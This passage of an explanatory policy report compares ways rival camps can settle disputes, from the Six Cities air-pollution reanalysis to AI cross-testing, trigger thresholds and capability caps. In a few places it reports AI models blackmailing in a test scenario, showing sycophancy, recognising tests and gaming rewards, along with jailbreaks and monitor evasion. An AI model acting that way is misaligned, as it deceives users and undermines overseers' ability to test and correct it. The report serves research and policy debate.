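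| Design | Who frames the question | Who chooses the investigators | If one side rejects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | The opponents | The opponents, who often do the work themselves | Each publishes its own reading of the same data |
| Joint fact-finding | The parties, usually with a mediator | The parties | It can walk away, but it has already approved the method |
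| Science court | The advocates | Both sides must accept the judges | The verdict is public but binds nobody |
| Jointly funded body | The body, after consulting the parties | The body | The report comes out anyway, and the sponsors can dispute it |

### Checking the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute, an American research body founded in 1980, typically gets half its money from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines. Its best-known investigation examined two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel.

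In the first, the Harvard Six Cities Study, Douglas Dockery and his colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the risk of death was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The second, by the American Cancer Society, followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found a 17% difference.

In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set a new limit on fine particles. Critics objected that the researchers might not have adjusted properly for smoking or lack of exercise, and that they had measured pollution for only a few years. Some critics also demanded the raw data because public money had helped pay for it, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Under pressure from industry, Congress and other scientists, Harvard asked the Institute in April 1997 to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later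 did the same.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the Institute involved both sides without letting either run the work. The Institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. The board excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limit. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticism of the research. Another critic, Frederick Lipfert, joined an advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations. A workshop of 75 people, including the original researchers, then discussed which questions the reanalysis should answer.

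Thirteen teams from North America and Europe applied to do the work. The overseers checked the best applicants for ties to Harvard and for research that promoted one side's position on the limit. They chose a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Under a written agreement, Krewski's team received the complete data on condition that they keep it in a secure computing facility, show it to nobody else, and return or destroy it afterwards. Dockery and the other original researchers answered questions and could publish comments in the final report, but they took no part in the analysis. A separate panel reviewed the results.

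Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. They found a few coding errors that made no real difference. Their estimates were 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% for the Cancer Society study. They then tested the link between pollution and death using other reasonable methods. The link held when they added physical activity and marital status, and when they let smoking habits change over time.

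Other tests weakened the link without removing it. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar air and similar death rates, and the estimates fell when the team allowed for this. They fell too when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, a gas that was also linked to deaths. In the Six Cities data, allowing for the decline in particles over time reduced the estimate substantially, but it remained statistically significant. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

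The reanalysis settled whether Dockery and the Cancer Society had calculated their results correctly, and largely settled whether the link depended on one choice of method. It left open how much of the harm came from particles rather than other pollutants. Because it used the same people's records, it also could not rule out every flaw in the original studies, a problem that new data can help more with. According to the Harvard Chan School, another of its studies used newer technology and statistics and reached the same main conclusion nearly 25 years after the first.

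The fight over access continued because only one trusted team had been able to see the data. That satisfied people who wanted a competent check, but not those who believed anyone should be able to examine the evidence behind a federal rule. The dispute also resumed whenever the EPA used the studies again. Harvard Magazine (2018) reports that the findings threatened the owners of fossil-fuel power stations, and that critics in Congress and the EPA attacked the work as "secret science". Power companies were not among the Institute's regular sponsors, so they had less stake in its verdict than carmakers did.

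In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the data. In 2018 the EPA, which had once relied on the studies, proposed to restrict its use of research whose underlying data were not public. The agency issued a final rule in January 2021, which a federal court threw out within weeks. Some supporters of these measures sincerely wanted openness. But the demand for public data was useful to opponents of the limits whatever the reanalysis had found, because the researchers could not meet it without breaking their promise to participants.

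### Eleven points of agreement

No joint investigation of AI risk has been as thorough, but the two best-known camps have tried to write down what they agree on. In July 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which their camps strongly disagreed, and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November.

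The statement has eleven points, several of which depend on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that, in that case, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This is a real concession because they committed in advance to how they would interpret one piece of evidence.

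They also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet and that alignment is unsolved. They thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let it control critical systems on its own. They wanted governments to hire technical experts and thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. They agreed that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous. Employees' reported fears about unreleased models have made this concern more pressing.

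The remaining disputes were mostly about what limits progress. The *AI 2027* group expected AI to improve very quickly once it automated AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to run short of things a laboratory can't supply, such as real-world data and experience. The *AI 2027* group thought AI would probably stop making careless everyday mistakes within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would take much longer, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

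Some of the shared expectations were specific enough to compare with events:

| Shared expectation in 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, with many cyber benchmarks saturated by June |
| Before strong AGI, AI will not work by itself for long periods | Doubtful, since Mythos Preview completed an attack that would take a person about 20 hours |
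| Before strong AGI, research will speed up, but not dramatically | In question, since METR's estimates implied that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 |
| AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029 | Too early to judge |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The *AI 2027* group may no longer agree |

In 2025, the *AI 2027* group only barely accepted the last of these statements, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. The group's November estimate put the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 as high as 65%, and anyone who accepts that upper figure could not sign the statement.

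The two sides promised to develop measures that would show early which future was coming, but their statement did not list any. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. It was a good question because events that both sides expect can't show which of them is right.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Even this test may not give a clear result. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Anthropic's published timeline places recursive self-improvement in early 2027. Unless the two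 camps agree beforehand on how much human help "self-improvement" can involve, they could watch the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had happened.

### Rival companies test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual filters switched off. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings, then published separate reports on 27 August.

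Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In an altered version of the blackmail scenario, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues said these figures were not directly comparable with those for other models.

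OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on the two Claude models. They were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to catch models inventing facts, while the OpenAI models refused less often but invented more answers.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software around Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had written some of its attacks to exploit weaknesses in its own models, so they may have missed other weaknesses in Claude. The findings that favoured a competitor are the most persuasive. Anthropic's praise for o3, for example, counts for more than OpenAI's own would have, because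 Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to publicise the model's faults.

The exercise could do little to bring sceptics and pessimists together, because the two companies were business rivals but did not disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Nobody who shared Summerfield and colleagues' view that such tests are contrived helped design the ones used here.

The companies have apparently not published a second round. iAfrica reported in 2025 that both planned to expand joint testing, despite a "brief fallout" when Anthropic cut off some of OpenAI's access to Claude. It also reported that Carlini hoped joint testing would become a "regular practice". But Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to be only a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale.

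The companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American outlet The Information, says their lawyers discussed a binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and kept none of the other's data. In September, Rai described the talks as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

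Ehsan suggests that liability makes any voluntary deal unstable. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, anyone who later sues can use the warning as evidence. A company can avoid that risk by staying out of the deal. A company testing a rival's model could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. If this is right, a law requiring every developer to take part would work better than a pact between two of them. Ehsan adds that without such a law, the two leading companies might end up approving each other's models and shutting out smaller competitors.

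In September, Elon Musk proposed a broader scheme in which rivals, including several Chinese companies, would test one another's models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he acknowledged the others had not agreed.

### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI have turned instead to outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Like Harvard in 1997, the companies hold information they can't simply publish. The Institute's agreement protected Harvard's raw data but let Krewski's team publish whatever it concluded, and Harvard did not choose the team.

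The companies have been slower to give up that control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential details but does not seek to approve the full text. Each company also picks its own evaluators. Sceptics who suspect the industry of exaggerating danger can object to that, and so can pessimists who suspect it of hiding danger.

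A jointly funded institute could choose the evaluators by open competition and put known critics on the oversight panel. It would have to work much faster than the institute that ran the air pollution reanalysis, which took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication. The data on deaths did not change during that time, but an AI model would be obsolete before a report that slow came out.

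### Agreement on measures

Joint work has more often helped opponents agree on what to do than on how large the risk is. Agreeing on what to do is easier because the same measure can be worth its cost on both sides' estimates. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI disaster at 36% and Ben puts it at 5%, and both think a disaster would cost $100 billion. Audits would cost $200 million and remove a tenth of the risk, which would reduce expected losses by $3.6 billion on Ana's estimate and $500 million on Ben's, so both would support them. A pause would cost $10 billion and remove half the risk, which would reduce expected losses by $18 billion on Ana's estimate but only $2.5 billion on Ben's, so only Ana would support it.

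- Audits are worth $3.6 billion to Ana and $500 million to Ben, so both support them.
- A pause is worth $18 billion to Ana and $2.5 billion to Ben, so only Ana supports it.

Their disagreement about the risk matters only for measures that one side thinks are worth the burden and the other does not. Audits are a small enough burden that both AI camps want them, but Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on deployment gives them little reason to join the *AI 2027* group in asking for a pause. Before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They also warned that even the easy measures would be hard to implement.

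Opponents are more likely to move closer together on a narrow question, such as whether Dockery's figures were right. Even there, nobody surveyed the critics before and after the reanalysis, so the evidence that it changed minds is indirect. In AI, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research would be a good subject for a joint investigation, given its influence on the *AI 2027* group. Lifland and Kapoor could both sit on the oversight panel, and a team that neither of them chose could examine the companies' records under a confidentiality agreement. If the estimate held up, Kapoor could still argue that faster research will run into obstacles outside the laboratory, but both camps would be using the same estimate.

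## Agreeing in advance what a result will require

Even if both camps accepted METR's estimate, they would still have to decide how large a speed-up should make a company stop. Governments face the same evidence dilemma, since early rules may do no good and late ones may not prevent the harm. Opponents can make this choice easier by agreeing, before anyone runs a test, on what each result will require.

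### How much proof to wait for

In 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal Science. They want scientific understanding, not hype, to inform AI policy, and they want policy to produce more evidence, such as by making companies disclose more. That approach depends on what counts as evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that have already happened.

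Other people ask for evidence because they think regulators are moving too fast. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, published an article called *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a very high standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks, especially new or hard-to-measure ones. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used the same demand to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks. Both papers therefore recommend similar first steps, and differ mainly in which mistake they present as more worrying.

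In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI rest only on personal judgement, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a well-tested theory to work from. They also say that nobody can check a forecaster's record on events this rare, and recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The survey in which a new question format greatly changed the median estimate supports their doubts. But those doubts apply equally to low and high estimates, so they give no reason to treat the risk as zero.

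The newsletter Planned Obsolescence expresses much more worry about extinction but some sympathy with this view. It compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true, and predicts that looser standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI rules. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. AI research can go out of date within months. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When METR began to study newer tools, participants dropped out or switched tasks to avoid working without AI, and the design no longer worked.

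When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can release the model if officials must show that it is dangerous, but not if the company must show that it is safe.

### One probability, two decisions

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that releasing a model would create a 10% chance of a cyberattack costing $50 billion. They also agree that a six-month delay would remove the danger by giving defenders time to fix their software. Ana thinks the delay would cost $2 billion in lost sales and productivity. Ben expects hospitals and laboratories to make good use of the model, so he puts the cost at $8 billion.

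| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of releasing now (10% × $50 billion) | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Delay | Release |
| Probability at which the costs are equal | 4% | 16% |

At any shared probability between 4% and 16%, Ana wants to delay and Ben wants to release. New evidence could still end the dispute by moving both their estimates above 16% or below 4%.

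A quick study would suit both of them. Suppose one month of testing could show for certain whether release would lead to the attack. The wait would cost Ben a sixth of his $8 billion, or $1.33 billion. He would then have a 10% chance of having to wait the other five months, which adds 0.1 × $6.67 billion, or $0.67 billion. His expected cost falls from $5 billion to $2 billion, and Ana's falls from $2 billion to $0.5 billion. If the study took the full six months, though, Ben would rather release the model now.

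So both gain from testing first and delaying only if the result is bad, provided that neither backs out once the result is known.

### How a trigger threshold works

A trigger threshold is a test result that the parties agree in advance will require a stated action. Ana and Ben could set one up in five steps:

1. Choose a measure. They count how often the model completes a simulated attack on a defended company network, and exclude attempts in which it cheats.
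2. Set a level. The trigger is 25 completed attacks in 50 attempts.
3. Name the tester. A government institute runs the test on a network that the developer has never seen.
4. State the action. For six months, the developer gives the model only to organisations that will use it to find and fix flaws.
5. Provide for appeal. The developer or an outside critic has two weeks to request a second test by another team, and the restriction stays in place meanwhile.

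The number of attempts matters because luck affects the score. If the trigger were 5 successes in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% would reach it 37% of the time. If it were 25 in 50, the same model would reach it only about 10% of the time. The longer test is also better at detecting models that should reach the trigger. A model with a true rate of 60% would reach it about 94% of the time, compared with 83% in the shorter test.

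This agreement settles much of the argument over what the test measured, because both sides have accepted the rules for counting. Naming a tester and allowing appeals settles part of the argument over whom to trust. Agreeing on the level and the action settles how much risk is acceptable, but only for this decision. Ana and Ben can still disagree about what the result implies for real networks and what future models will do. They can keep the agreement even if they give the result very different likelihood ratios.

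Their disagreement can make the agreement easier to reach. Ben doubts that the model will reach the level, so he thinks he probably won't have to act on his promise, while Ana thinks the restriction will probably be needed. But if the model does reach the level, Ben has to accept a restriction he didn't expect, which gives him a strong reason to look for faults in the test.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

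Anthropic was the first AI company to adopt thresholds of this kind, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It committed to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, and to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce them in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

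The policy changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company applied its stricter safeguards to the relevant models. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would create more agreement about the risks and persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found only a little of that effect.

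The main reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It introduced the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but a company that is unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold is in a weak position to tell its rivals to stop.

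In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it requires a public risk report every three to six months. Semafor reported that a board member preferred this flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

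The prospect of changing one's mind is an odd objection to a commitment, since people make commitments partly to guard against it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust it. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned everyone that the company considered the danger serious, and they doubted that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect if the release went ahead.

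They still viewed the change fairly favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. This is reasonable, but it also shows how little a threshold can do when one company chooses the measure, runs the test and bears the consequences. Nobody outside Anthropic had agreed to anything, so its rivals had no duty to respond when a model approached the threshold.

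### An order with no stated threshold

In June 2026 the US government acted on a safety finding without first announcing what kind of finding would lead it to act. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

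Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cyber tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that the company had agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

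The public could see only one of the five parts of a trigger threshold, the action. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell how serious a jailbreak had to be to trigger a suspension, who had judged this one, or what would be enough to end the suspension. Other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same order. Depending on whether people thought the model was dangerous or safe, they could suspect that officials had given in too early or had never had good grounds for the order.

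A government can't list every danger in advance, and it sometimes has to act within hours. It could still promise to publish its reasons within a few days, along with the result that would end the order. It would need to choose that result carefully. AISI's automated attack worked even against the best-defended systems, so requiring that a model have no jailbreaks would probably ban every frontier model. Officials could instead measure how much skilled work a jailbreak takes and how much more harm an attacker can do with it.

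### A limit based on predicting text

The most ambitious proposal came from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits to their models' progress, measured partly by perplexity. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, made a similar proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

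Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

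OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit not to go below an agreed loss until they have reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models. One such goal would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

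Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) noted that OpenAI had set no number, date or referee. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal had a measure and a rough idea of what action to take, but people were already arguing about the measure.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own. He objected that loss describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, can make it much more capable while its loss hardly changes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's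 Loss Curve*, and the Chinese site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* give his figures for four OpenAI models, using a capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize a score instead of doing what people want, so the cap might make models less safe.

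The figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki wanted "perplexity and other measurements" and had already listed loss's failure to count later training among its weaknesses. Kaplan wants a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both want to know, before anyone builds a more capable model, whether people can still monitor the existing one. An agreement could set limits on both loss and Kaplan's measures and require a model to stay within all of them.

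Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies measure loss on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI measured its published figures on its internal code. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could make a direct comparison because its model divides text as OpenAI's do and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Microsoft's model scored 0.819. Mowshowitz wants every developer to publish such figures, even though OpenAI's show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

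### Where the argument goes next

Laws that measure models by computing power have a similar problem. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many rules assume AI advances mainly through larger pretraining runs, although companies were turning to other methods. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less. If Kaplan's figure includes all the later training that the law counts, most of those models fall outside the definition, even though some were among the most capable in the world.

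Tests of ability go out of date too. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a threshold can depend on a score that both sides have good reason to doubt.

People who accept the measure may still reject the tester. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. An appeal procedure would establish in advance whose judgement counts while the two disagree.

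Some commitments are almost impossible for outsiders to test. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but it exempted safety work and decides for itself what qualifies. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a definition that experts could apply consistently even if companies relabelled their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research.

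Developers can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. The February version replaced it with a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company may have had good reasons, but the new threshold was higher, and the policy no longer required a full case that the risks were acceptable. AI Futures forecasters already estimate the speed-up at 1.7 times or more, so a small change in the method or the baseline could decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

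Companies may not be free to agree on thresholds by themselves. Infobae reports that in September 2026 four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back their products. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments or other outsiders to impose restraint. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the accusation of collusion and remove much of Anthropic's worry about stopping alone.

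Any such law would have to change as models change. Reviews every four years, as under the Montreal Protocol, would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so frequent revision is possible. But a company that can revise its rules at any time can also do so after seeing a bad result. Fixing review dates in advance would make this harder, especially if every change applied only to models that nobody had tested yet. To replace a measure, testers could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that everyone could see whether the new level was stricter.

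The agreement could also say what an inconclusive result requires. Ana and Ben might decide that 20 to 24 completed attacks would lead to a one-month restriction while a second team ran more tests. Nobody would have to argue about the burden of proof after a close result. The developer would also have less reason to deny that its model was near the line, because a one-month restriction would hurt it much less than a six-month one. The longer restriction could end automatically unless a new test showed that the danger remained. That might persuade Ben to accept a lower threshold.
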